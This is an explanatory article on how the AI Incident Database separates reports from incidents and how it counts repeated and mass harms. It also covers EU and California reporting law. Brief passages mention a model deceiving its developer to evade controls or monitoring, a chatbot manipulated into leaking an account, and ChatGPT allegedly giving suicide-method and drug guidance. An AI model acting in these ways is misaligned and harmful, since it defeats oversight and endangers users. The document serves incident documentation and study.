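# Reports and incidents in the AI Incident Database

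## The database and its two kinds of record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of harms and near harms involving AI systems. The machine learning researcher Sean McGregor founded it, and a small group of editors maintains it. It has two kinds of record. A report is a document, such as a newspaper article, and an incident is the event it describes. One incident can have many reports.

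For example, Incident 3 covers the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners, a Lion Air flight off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. On both flights, a bad sensor reading caused an automated flight-control system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, the paper that introduced the database, McGregor (2020) counted 18 reports on the crashes, all under this one incident.

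### Where the database came from

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, says he began his work in late 2018. By 2020 several other people were keeping lists of AI failures in Google Docs or on GitHub, but anyone looking for a particular kind of failure had to page through the links. Some of these people gave their lists to the new database. It launched publicly in November 2020, with the Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*. Technology companies fund the Partnership, and corporate partners and civil society groups share its board seats. The database later moved to the Responsible AI Collaborative, which McGregor and his colleagues set up to look after it.

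McGregor borrowed the basic idea for the AI Incident Database (AIID) from aviation, where investigators file what they learn from each crash or close call in a shared database. He credits this practice with much of the industry's safety record. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Aviation strictly separates accidents, which involve substantial damage or loss of life, from incidents, which only raise the risk of an accident. A cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns someone. In the AIID, both kinds of event are called incidents, whether a crash with 189 dead or a narrow escape. Its criteria are also looser in general. The AIID's *Defining an "AI Incident"* attributes this to the lack of a settled definition of artificial intelligence, which is why the editors work from a set of rules that grows as new cases arrive.

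The second model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a number. It had 141,076 entries when McGregor wrote. The numbers let a software vendor, a researcher and a severity-scoring system refer to the same flaw. Incident numbers serve the same purpose in the AIID. Incident 3, for example, now has labels from four separate classification schemes, some from outside groups such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

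A monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has more than one entry for the Boeing crashes. The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020), from February, covers allegations that Boeing employees misled regulators. The OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020), from June, covers the design changes that regulators wanted before the plane could fly again. Treating those entries as separate events would count the same crashes at least twice. AIID editors would normally file both stories as further reports on an existing incident.

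### Report, incident, incident ID and near harm

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the current definitions. Daniel Atherton is the database's lead editor, and the working standard is Version 2 of the guide, dated October 1, 2026.

A report is one source document, stored with its own title, author, date and text. It can be a news article, court filing, regulator's notice or social media post. The database also calls a report an "incident report".

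An incident is an alleged event in which an AI system is implicated in harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. "Implicated" means that the system played an important part in the chain of events, though it need not be the main cause. Editors apply a but-for test, asking whether the particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Harm includes financial loss, damage to a reputation and interference with civil liberties as well as physical injury. An incident must be a specific event, and the database separately records dangers that have not yet led to one as "issues".

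The term "AI system" is also broad. Atherton and McGregor include the sensors, rules, human operators and workflows around a model. MCAS is still a borderline case because, according to a note in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 3* record, it is unclear whether the system used any machine learning or just sophisticated rules.

An incident ID is a numbered record in which editors define the scope of one incident, summarize it, and attach its reports. People often use "incident" for both the event and the record, which is usually harmless, but editors decide what a record covers and can change their decision. In 2020 McGregor described incident 3 as covering both Boeing crashes. By January 2026 its description mentioned only the Lion Air crash, although its title still had the plural "Crashes". The Ethiopian crash was listed lower on the page as an unreviewed "variant", the database's term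 for a separate event with the same system and similar causes and harms. The reports attached at that time fit the narrower description better, since 18 of the 19 are from 2018, before the Ethiopian crash.

A near harm is an event in which harm could easily have followed but something outside the AI system prevented it. If a robot starts moving dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. So is a voice-cloning scam in which a bank employee stops the customer from sending money. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event usually isn't a near harm, because the safeguard worked as designed. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on would usually be neither a harm nor a near harm.

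### What each record contains

One of the documents under incident 3 is The Seattle Times' *Pilots struggled against Boeing's 737 MAX control system* (2018), which has the number 374 among the reports. Here are its main fields beside those of the incident ID:

| Field | Report 374 | Incident 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The newspaper's headline | "Crashes with Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS)" |
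| Date | When the newspaper published the article | When the event happened, entered as October 27, 2018 |
| Text | The article itself | One sentence from the editors on the Lion Air crash |
| People and organizations | The article's author | Boeing as alleged developer and deployer; passengers and crew as harmed parties |
| Links | The article's web address (URL) | The attached reports |

Newer incident IDs also have a field for the implicated systems, which lists the product or model and its general class. The description is usually one paragraph of about 500 characters.

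Everything in the report column comes from the source, and editors are supposed to leave it alone. They may strip out advertisements, menus and cookie notices when they convert a web page to plain text, but they may not paraphrase the story or quietly improve it. Atherton and McGregor treat this work as preserving evidence, and they advise keeping the original file when a badly formatted source needs heavy cleaning, so that another editor can check the result.

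Because the database keeps its sources in their original words, a reader can spot two problems in the record for Incident 3. The incident date is October 27, but the plane crashed on October 29, according to the Seattle Times article. (One of the classification schemes on the incident's page has the correct date.) The deployer field is also odd because it names Boeing. Atherton and McGregor define a deployer as whoever selected, operated or used the system in the real-world setting, which sounds more like Lion Air.

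Editors write the incident column themselves, summarizing what the sources allege or establish. They don't independently investigate each claim, and an incident title is not a finding that a company broke the law or that a technical fault caused the harm. While a lawsuit is pending, editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly". They can state a violation directly once a court or regulator has formally found one, but if a company settles without admitting anything, they still describe the wrongdoing as alleged. The party fields use the same cautious wording, so incident 3 lists Boeing as the "alleged" developer.

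In 2020 the database deliberately gave incidents no titles. McGregor's reasons were that descriptions of an event tend to change as people learn more about it, and that the Partnership's corporate and nonprofit members would have struggled to agree on titles. A Partnership working group had run into similar disagreement in 2018, when it considered endorsing a Google competition meant to reduce bias in computer vision but gave up because members could not agree on whether computer vision should get better at analyzing people. The original plan was therefore to supply a number and the documents for each incident and let outside groups add the summaries.

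Editors now write a title for every incident. They try to choose wording that won't need to change after the next lawsuit or corporate response, and they hedge what is in dispute. This partly answers both of McGregor's old objections, and a list of titles is easier to use than a list of numbers. However, it also gives the database an editorial voice, which its founder had tried to avoid.

### Why one incident has many reports

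If the editors write a summary anyway, one good source per incident might seem enough. McGregor had three reasons for collecting more.

People often disagree about what went wrong, and several reports can preserve the disagreement in a way that a single-sentence description can't. In the Boeing case, the argument was over how much to blame the technology and how much to blame people. The Seattle Times pointed to three factors. First, MCAS had a potential design flaw, and Boeing had told airlines too little about the system. Second, the pilots fought MCAS as it pushed the nose down 26 times but never switched it off, although the crew on the previous day's flight had met the same fault, switched it off and landed safely. Third, Lion Air had kept flying the plane without fixing the sensor. An editorial under the same incident number, USA Today's *What we've got here is a failure to communicate*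 (2018), faults Boeing for leaving the new feature out of the flight manual.

McGregor also thought the number of reports would roughly indicate public interest, since heavily reported incidents tend to be more damaging, more sensational or both. He expected incident 3 to reach thousands of reports once the public could submit them, but it had 19 in January 2026. Two of those have the same headline, one on the Associated Press site and the other on Courthouse News, which credits the Associated Press. For this incident, at least, the count seems to depend more on when people stopped collecting articles than on how much the public cared.

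The last reason is about search, and I think it has held up best of the three.

Different writers use different words for the same event, so each added report gives a search more words to match. Neither the title nor the description of incident 3 contains "anti-stall", "autopilot" or "angle of attack", but its reports do. In 2020 a search for "translate" returned 40 reports. They included coverage of incident 72, in which a machine translation turned a man's "good morning" post into "attack them" and led to his arrest. A product manager planning a translation feature could find that case without already knowing about it.

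### "Incident report" in law

Lawmakers use similar words for a filing that a company must make to an authority. An AIID report, by contrast, usually comes from a third party such as a journalist, and no one is obliged to submit it. Atherton has contributed 3,336 reports, according to the AI Incident Database's *About* page, and anonymous submitters come next with 934. Companies have a reason not to submit reports because, as McGregor points out, a plaintiff's lawyer would want to find a written record of harm.

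The European Union's AI Act creates one such duty to file. Under the European Commission's *Article 3* text, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
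- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* text requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. They must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Few such filings are likely soon, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the main high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

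California's law is narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its term is "critical safety incident", and it covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results
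- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports.

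These categories only partly overlap with the AIID's. A court filing with citations that a chatbot invented can end up in the AIID, but would not trigger SB 53. If a model deceives its developer without hurting anyone, that could be a critical safety incident in California but not an AIID incident, unless there was a near harm.

The other big difference is that AIID reports are public, while developers submit California's reports confidentially, through a portal described on the Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. SB 53 exempts those reports from the state's public records law. A company's filing could still become an AIID report if it were made public, and Atherton and McGregor prefer official notices and company disclosures as the founding source for a new incident ID. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report to the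 Legislature each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

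## Deciding which incident a report belongs to

In Atherton and McGregor's procedure, editors first enter a new source into the database as a report. They then attach it to an existing incident ID, create a new ID for it, file it as an issue, or leave it out of the collection.

Anyone can submit a document through a form on the website. Submissions go to a review page listed in the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries*. On the form, the submitter marks the document as an incident report or an issue report. Another field is for incident IDs. The submitter enters an existing ID only if the source covers that same event, and leaves the field blank if the event is new. Atherton and McGregor say that anyone who can't tell whether the event is new should keep the report and ask for an editorial review rather than guess.

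Leaving the field blank amounts to claiming that the database has no record of the event, so editors search first. They look through the incident summaries and try likely company names, system names, alternate spellings, places, court cases and distinctive phrases from the source. The search has to be this thorough because two accounts of one event can look quite different. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two articles about an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey where a machine punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline gives the number of workers treated (54), and the other gives the number sent to the hospital (24). One article attributes the accident to "an automated machine" and the other to a robot. Both articles belong to incident 2, whose title uses the term "bear spray".

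Editors can also search a downloaded copy of the database, but it may lack incidents added since the copy was made. They therefore check the live site last, before creating a new ID.

### The five inclusion questions

If the search finds nothing, the editor has to decide whether the event qualifies as an incident. Atherton and McGregor break this down into five questions:

1. Is there a specific event? A traceable series of occurrences will do, but a general trend or criticism won't.
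2. Can the editor identify an AI system? The exact model may be unknown, as long as the source establishes that some AI capability was involved.
3. Did the system help cause the harm?
4. Was there harm or credible near harm, to someone or something the editor can name, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Is the evidence good enough? The basic facts need support from at least one source, and the editor must be able to describe any uncertainty without speculating.

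To decide whether an AI system is implicated in a harm, editors use the but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI system. Suppose a company collects employee data to train a model, and the data leak because someone set the access permissions wrongly. This event is outside the database's scope because AI had nothing to do with the leak. If an attacker talks a support chatbot into handing over a customer's account, the chatbot is implicated, even though the attacker is more to blame.

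Sometimes nobody can answer the but-for question with confidence. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the question is about something that didn't happen, and that the facts needed to answer it may be unavailable. Even the company that runs a system may have kept poor logs or lost them. Editors who work from newspaper articles usually know less than the company.

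The threshold for harm is fairly low. A court filing that a lawyer had to correct can qualify, and so can an unjustified account suspension. A chatbot outage usually doesn't, even if thousands of people complain, unless it leads to more serious harm, such as interrupted emergency care. The same mistake can be an incident in one case and not in another. If a lawyer deletes a chatbot's invented legal citation from a private draft, there is normally no incident, but there is one if the lawyer files it with a court.

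Editors need a lot of judgment to answer these questions. In *Editor's Story* (Atherton, Lam and colleagues, 2023), a set of interviews with the database's editors, Khoa Lam says the biggest challenge is deciding whether something is an incident at all. Atherton and McGregor let editors set a rule aside if following it to the letter would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence. Editors leave a short note if this affects what the record covers.

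### Later documents about the same event

Reports that describe the same event go under the same incident ID, even if later ones add victims, correct the figures or describe what happened in court.

A lawsuit, recall, sanction or regulator's inquiry normally doesn't create a new incident, even if it comes years later and gets more news coverage than the original event. It is a later stage of the same incident, and the harm that led to it is already in the database. The editor adds a document about it as a further report on the existing incident. If the document describes a concrete action taken because of the incident, such as a fine or an investigation, the editor can also record that action as a "response". The editor changes the incident's description only if the new document alters the essential facts about the event, the harm or the AI system's part in it.

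A later document can still reveal events missing from the database. A carmaker's recall notice, for example, might list three crashes when the database has only one. The recall is a response to all three, but the two missing crashes are separate incidents, and the notice can serve as the first report for each. A class action can also reveal an unrecorded incident.

One report can belong to several incidents, although Atherton and McGregor call their rule "many-to-one" because many reports can share one incident. Kate Perkins, an editor in *Editor's Story*, describes finding articles that cover multiple AI harms and mapping each article to all the incidents it covers.

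Some existing records fit the same-event rule poorly. Incident 711, for example, is titled "NHTSA Opens New Probe into Tesla's Autopilot Following More than a Dozen Fatal Accidents" (NHTSA is the US road safety regulator). Under the rule, coverage of the probe should be filed as later reports on the accidents. But Paeth and colleagues explain that coverage of such investigations often lumps crashes together without enough detail to tell them apart. Without that detail, an editor can't attach a report to a separate incident for each crash.

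### Issues and hazards

At first the database had no place for documents that described a danger but no harmful event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of them in the review queue two years after the public launch, when the editors had accepted more than 2,000 reports on over 300 incidents. The editors didn't want to reject these documents, which could help people prevent harm, so they created the "issue" as a second, looser category.

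They took the idea from computer security, where a flaw in a piece of software is a separate thing from an event in which the flaw exposes someone's data. A company shouldn't need to wait for the second before fixing the first. Their blog post announcing the change, also called *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), has three examples of articles that fail as incidents:

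- A story about an AI "prosecutor" in China, because the harm had not happened yet.
- A story about the risks of deepfakes in online relationships, because it had no specific case.
- A story about altered street signs that fool machine learning systems, because nobody had exploited the weakness.

A harder case involved Israeli security forces' use of facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about it, which the editors were holding until they knew of a case where the system had misidentified a Palestinian. McGregor and colleagues considered treating the system's existence as a harm to privacy and to freedom from discrimination. But they saw a problem with the but-for test, since the checkpoints' human operators might impose much the same harms without the software. Filing the reports as issues would keep them in the database without settling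 that question, and editors could attach them to a new incident if they learned of a misidentification.

Whether editors file something as an issue or an incident depends heavily on what someone alleges. For an incident, a source has to claim that harm occurred, though editors don't have to prove it. The sorting has not always been consistent. In 2023 the database listed a cybersecurity firm's test of an AI password cracker as an issue, but it listed a British journalist's use of an AI copy of his voice to get into his own bank account as incident 485. Both look like demonstrations of a weakness. Under the 2026 guide, a demonstration without real exploitation or credible near harm is presumed not to be an incident, so an editor might well file the journalist's story as an issue today.

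The OECD's counterpart to the database's "issue" is "hazard". Paeth and colleagues expected "hazard" to prevail because people who work on product safety already use it. They planned to align the database's issues with the OECD's hazards. Two years later, Atherton and McGregor still used "issue".

A report can therefore belong to no incident. It still has its own number and text, and people can search for it alongside the others.

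### Six documents about robotaxis

Here is an invented example, which extends a shorter one from Atherton and McGregor. On March 3, a driverless taxi stops in a narrow street and blocks an ambulance for several minutes, delaying a patient's treatment. Over the following months, an editor receives six documents:

| Document | Where it goes |
|---|---|
| A local newspaper's story about the blocked ambulance | New incident A |
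| A second outlet's story, with its own interviews | Incident A |
| A regulator's notice that it is investigating the obstruction | Incident A |
| The patient's lawsuit against the robotaxi company | Incident A |
| A story about another robotaxi blocking an ambulance on April 5 | New incident B |
| A magazine article on the risks of robotaxis, with no specific event | Issue |

The local story passes all five questions. There is a specific event, an automated driving system, a patient who received treatment late, and a source that supports these facts. The ambulance would also probably have got through if the taxi had not been there. The second outlet, the regulator and the patient's lawyers all add information about March 3, but none of them describes a new obstruction. The story about April 5 does. (The editor might record that obstruction as a "variant" of the first, but it would still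 be a distinct event.)

The result is six reports, two incidents and one issue, which is itself one of the six reports. Counting every article and filing as an incident would give six incidents, three times the real number. Leaving out the magazine article would still give five.

If the lawsuit also covered the April obstruction, the editor could attach it to both incidents without changing the totals. If the regulator's notice listed a third obstruction from February that no one had reported, the same six documents would describe three incidents. If the second outlet had only reprinted the local newspaper's story, the editor would have good reason not to add it, because Atherton and McGregor discourage redundant copies, and there would be five reports of the same events.

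### Software that suggests a match

An editor who has never heard of incident A could easily create a duplicate when the lawsuit arrives. In 2022 three students at Oregon State University built a tool to help with this. A language model called Longformer converts the text of a new report into a long list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning (Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson, 2022, *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents*). Each incident has a similar list, which is the average of the lists for its reports. The tool compares the new list with those of all the incidents and returns the IDs of the incidents with the closest lists.

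Editors were using the tool to catch duplicates when the students described it, and the submission form also showed its suggestions to anyone who pasted in at least 256 characters, not counting spaces. To test the tool, the students checked whether it could match reports already in the database to their own incidents. It was right about 94% of the time. It did worse on short texts, and it processed only about the first 2,000 words of long ones. The students also noticed that incidents with few reports might get lower similarity scores, which would be a problem because editors are probably most likely to forget obscure incidents.

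Three years later, Russo and colleagues wrote that people still linked reports to incidents by hand, and tried several newer methods on a copy of the database from October 2024. They removed the issues, which left 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, and trained the models on three quarters of the data. For each test report, a model ranked the existing incidents by similarity. The best model put the right incident in its top three 98% of the time, or 77% when it had only titles. A standard keyword-matching method managed 58%, even with the full text.

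These are good results, but both tests were easier than an editor's job because every test report belonged to an incident already in the database. In practice, an editor often has to decide whether a report belongs to any existing incident, and a ranking has a top entry even when the event is new. For example, articles about the two robotaxi obstructions would use much the same words, so a tool that measures similarity would rank incident A first for the April story. A person would still have to notice that the dates are different.

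Russo and colleagues left testing their ranking with working editors to future research. They present it as a way to help editors find candidates, which seems the right use for it. Atherton and McGregor are similarly cautious about another tool, which suggests company or product names that might be duplicates. They tell editors never to merge two names based on the similarity score alone, and to open the original source before relying on anything software has fetched, summarized or suggested.

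### Repairing mistakes

When two incident IDs turn out to cover the same event, editors keep one and retire the other, moving its reports to the remaining record and leaving a notice at the old number. The AI Incident Database's *Citation record for Incident 88*, for instance, is now a short notice that the incident is a duplicate of incident 1057, that its reports have moved there, and that new reports and citations should go there too. Readers who follow an old citation to incident 88 can still find the reports, but they have to go to incident 1057 themselves because the page doesn't redirect automatically.

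Editors also sometimes need to change what an incident covers, for example when a new source shows that two events were one. Atherton and McGregor want them to correct errors openly and explain any such change in a note. Otherwise, a researcher returning to an incident number might not realize that it now refers to something different. The website also has a public page of reports flagged for possible problems.

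The most serious mistakes are in the original reporting. Suppose a politician dismisses an embarrassing recording as a deepfake, newspapers repeat the claim, and an editor creates an incident. Forensic analysts then conclude that the recording is genuine. The politician's reputation may have suffered, but no AI system was involved. When later evidence undermines a central claim like this, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to pause adding reports or to revise the record to reflect the doubt. If the evidence no longer supports any AI involvement, editors may have to reclassify the record or remove it from the incident collection, however many articles are attached to it.

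## Repeated, ongoing and mass harms

The same-event rule only works if editors can tell where one event ends and the next begins. This is easy for a single event such as a blocked ambulance, but much harder when a system makes the same mistake thousands of times or causes harm gradually over several years.

In 2022, McGregor and colleagues asked whether each misidentification by facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints would be a separate incident if people reported every one.

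Each would involve a different person on a particular day, so the definition seems to allow it. But every new incident takes time from an editor, and then from the people who investigate and classify it. McGregor and colleagues expected that processing every event by hand would quickly overwhelm the staff. In their view, editors can either research a few incidents carefully or try to record every occurrence of the same problem and learn less about each.

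Popular chatbots make the trade-off worse. Paeth and colleagues point out that when a product has millions of monthly users, even rare false answers can affect thousands of people.

### Variants

The proposed solution was the "variant". Under the 2022 definition, an event is a variant of a known incident if it has the same causes, produces similar harms and involves the same AI systems. The first misidentification at the checkpoints would be a full incident, and later ones would be variants listed under it. This would take editors much less work.

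A variant also doesn't need a published source. Someone who got a harmful chatbot answer similar to one in a known incident could submit it directly. In their blog post, McGregor and colleagues said they wanted to build large collections of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use for safety testing. They planned to start with text from generative models and expected the growth in incidents to "soon become vertical".

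Variants don't have incident numbers of their own, so the 2022 paper also proposed a longer identifier, NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#. The namespace is the organization that issues the number. For example, AIID:3.1 could mean the first variant of the AIID's incident 3, while a plain "3" would still mean the original incident. The AIID was the only namespace at the time, but McGregor and colleagues hoped that countries would set up compatible databases with their own namespaces.

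The three conditions have changed slightly since then:

| Condition | 2022 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | The same | The same |
| Causes | The same | Substantially similar |
| Harms | Similar | Substantially similar |

The looser wording on causes is sensible, because editors working from news articles can rarely show that two failures had exactly the same cause. Atherton and McGregor are otherwise cautious about variants. They usually prefer to give two events separate IDs and link them as "related incidents" if the system is unknown in either event or the mechanism differs substantially. Editors can also create a full incident when a variant would hide distinct people, places, official responses or historical significance. The guide has a standard note for explaining that choice, but it doesn't mention the 2022 identifier.

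Variants seem to be rare in the live database. Incident 3 had one, for the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The pages for incidents 101, 348, 1486 and 1585, all discussed below, have none, though two of those incidents each affected thousands of people. The database has public views for images, word counts and reporting delays, but not for variants.

Instead, editors mostly give similar events separate IDs. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 IDs added from May through July 2026. Seven have titles that mention Waymo robotaxis, including one about a robotaxi that drove into floodwater and one about a robotaxi that caught fire after driving over a firework. Those mechanisms are different enough to justify separate incidents. However, another of the seven covers several robotaxis that entered closed construction zones in two states, so the editors did group some of the Waymo events.

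### Harms with no clear start or end

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes accusations against parents who had made small paperwork mistakes, such as leaving out a signature. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents and caregivers were falsely accused, most of them from low-income families. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

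The AI Incident Database records the whole scandal as a single incident, number 101. The Japanese version of its page, *インシデント 101*, lists six reports, which differ on when the harm began and how many people it affected. One gives a figure of 26,000 families since 2013, and another gives more than 20,000 parents. A third opens with a mother who received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay benefits going back to 2008.

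The incident date is September 1, 2018, long after that letter. The scandal became public in 2018, which may explain the choice, but under the current guide the date of the earliest documented harm would be preferable. The incident's end is just as hard to date. Paeth and colleagues note that the accusations led to many children being taken into foster care, and that nobody knows exactly when the faulty algorithm entered the process.

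They also describe a tension between treating the scandal as one incident and treating the harm to each family as a separate incident. Each family had its own accusation and debt, so separate incidents would be defensible. But the public sources describe only a few families in detail, and thousands of nearly empty records would have little use. The government's resignation also makes sense only as a response to the whole scandal.

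A broad record can collect loosely related reports, though. Two of the six reports are about a welfare algorithm in Rotterdam, which the consulting firm Accenture originally developed for the city. That is a different system run by a different authority, so under the same-event rule those reports probably belong in another record.

The AI Incident Database also counts a police facial recognition program in New Orleans as one incident. Cameras sent officers automated alerts, and officers reportedly made arrests based on them. Each arrest might have been a separate incident. The database dates the incident to May 19, 2025, when The Washington Post published its investigation, a choice made "for convenience" according to the editor's description.

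### Harms visible only in aggregate

Investigators in the Dutch case could in principle list everyone harmed, but that isn't possible for incident 348, which concerns YouTube's recommendations after the 2020 US presidential election. The incident entry is based on a 2022 study by Bisbee, Brown and colleagues, *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*.

Researchers asked participants to rate their concern about election fraud from zero to 100 and to click through a series of recommended videos. YouTube offered the more skeptical participants an average of 12 videos about election fraud, compared with 4 for the less skeptical, according to *YouTube more likely to direct election fraud videos to users already skeptical*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

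It is unclear whether this harmed any of them. Some of the videos argued against the fraud claims. James Bisbee, the lead researcher, said in Washington Square News' *YouTube recommends more election fraud videos to skeptics, NYU study finds* (2022) that he didn't think the recommendations had radicalized people, or that eight extra videos could explain anyone's decision to go to the Capitol on January 6. He did think the algorithm had an influence of its own. If there was harm, it was mainly to public debate, through small effects on very many people. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 348* nonetheless lists "YouTube users skeptical of US election results" as a harmed party.

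Paeth and colleagues defended including such cases. They consider harms to society among the most pressing to identify, but also among the hardest to analyze and compare. Under Atherton and McGregor's stricter guide, a study that finds a statistical disparity but no identifiable events should be an issue, not an incident. All three reports under incident 348 are about the same study, so an editor would probably file them as issues today. This would be more consistent with the rest of the database, but would make harms spread thinly over millions of people harder to find among the incidents.

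### Campaigns and the episodes within them

Influence operations pose a different problem, because one operation can include hundreds of posts and a single post can become its own news story. For example, the database has one incident for Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine and another for a deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president.

Version 2 of the guide explicitly allows records for both a campaign and an episode within it. A campaign can be one incident if the source presents it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. An episode can have its own ID if people would have reason to look it up separately, perhaps because it has its own date, victim or official response. Editors should link the two as related incidents, not merge them as duplicates. They shouldn't create an ID for every post, image or target.

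The same report can support both records, so reports and incidents have a many-to-many relationship. Usually, though, several reports cover one incident.

Editors were already attaching reports to both large and small incidents before the new guide. For example, they attached The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025) to incident 1192, about a 16-year-old who died by suicide after allegedly receiving guidance on methods from ChatGPT, and to incident 1253, about large-scale mental health crises allegedly associated with the chatbot. The article covers the teenager's death, but its reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died.

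Nobody was running a campaign here, so the new rule doesn't strictly apply, but the reason for having two records is similar. People studying the lawsuit over the teenager's death need the first, while those studying the wider pattern need the second. The incidents have six and three reports respectively, but they share this article, so there are at most eight different documents.

### Four incidents of very different sizes

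These rules produce incidents that differ enormously in size:

| Incident | What it covers | Incident date |
|---|---|---|
| 1585 | More than 8,000 Discord users wrongly banned | July 7, 2026 |
| 1486 | AI-themed investment scams, reportedly across 15,500 web domains | October 1, 2025 |
| 1477 | Scammers seeking a vet payment from a couple in St. Petersburg, Florida, with an AI image of their missing puppy | January 20, 2026 |
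| 1478 | Scammers seeking a vet payment from a family in Deltona, Florida, with AI images of their missing dog | April 12, 2026 |

The Discord record is the easiest to defend as a single incident. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026), the messaging platform's automated moderation flagged harmless pictures of grids, spreadsheets and chessboards, and a bug then turned temporary upload restrictions into bans. The bans had the same cause and the same remedy. Although a single unjustified suspension can qualify as an incident, readers would learn almost nothing more from over 8,000 separate records. The OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026) also treats the bans as one incident.

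Deciding what the incident covered still took some judgment. One of the two reports is Discord's statement, which mentions about 200 bans over a weekend, while the other is a news story about more than 8,000 bans since May. The incident date is the day Discord acknowledged the problem, and the editor explains in a note that the bans had started earlier.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1486* (2026) is more doubtful. It describes a "scam network" that used Keitaro, a commercial tool for tracking advertisements, to hide its pages from security reviewers. Its main source, Infoblox's *Inside Keitaro Abuse* (2026), a study by two security companies, doesn't describe a single network. The 15,500 domains are all those the researchers found in malicious use with Keitaro over four months, including some that spread software for stealing information. Many separate groups used them, and only some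 of those groups used AI.

The incident's title is much closer to "Massive AI investment scam network spans 15,500 domains", the headline of its other report, a summary by the security company Malwarebytes. The incident date is the start of the researchers' study period, not of the scams. The researchers had been tracking one of the groups since May 2025 and another since at least 2024. Under the October guide's criteria of common actors and a common objective, the incident would be hard to justify as one campaign.

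The two dog scams, by contrast, used the same method but had different victims, cities and dates. Atherton and McGregor usually prefer separate incidents when sources document such differences independently. The second scam wouldn't easily qualify as a variant of the first either, because neither title identifies the image generator. If evidence showed that the same people ran both scams, editors could link the incidents without merging them.

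### Are the boundaries arbitrary?

The database arguably has no consistent unit for counting incidents. One ID can cover thousands of wrongful bans or a single attempt to cheat a couple. Another editor could have combined the dog scams into a single incident about fake vet bills, or split the investment scams by criminal group.

Other databases group incidents differently. The OECD's *ChatGPT Implicated in Multiple Fatal Incidents* (2026) combines a drug overdose in California, two poisonings in South Korea and a shooting in Florida. The events had little in common beyond ChatGPT and the resulting legal action. The OECD also covers the overdose separately in *California Teen Dies After ChatGPT Provides Drug Advice* (2026) and the poisonings in *South Korean Woman Used ChatGPT to Plan Fatal Drug Poisonings* (2026). Its monitor collects and classifies news automatically, so these overlaps may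 not be deliberate policy.

The AIID editors decide whether to create a separate record mainly by asking whether it would help people find past failures and learn from them. A fraud investigator could well want to find each dog scam, but 8,000 pages about the same Discord bug would not be useful. Editors are also supposed to leave a note when they depart from the default rules for an incident's boundary or date.

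Atherton also acknowledges how much depends on the editor. The summer 2026 batch has a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because he noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and worked backward through local coverage. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

This is a good answer for someone searching the database, but a weaker one for anyone who needs incidents to be comparable, for example to count them. The notes on incidents 1486 and 1585 explain the dates, and the note on 1486 also points to a related group of scams, but neither explains why so much harm shares one ID.

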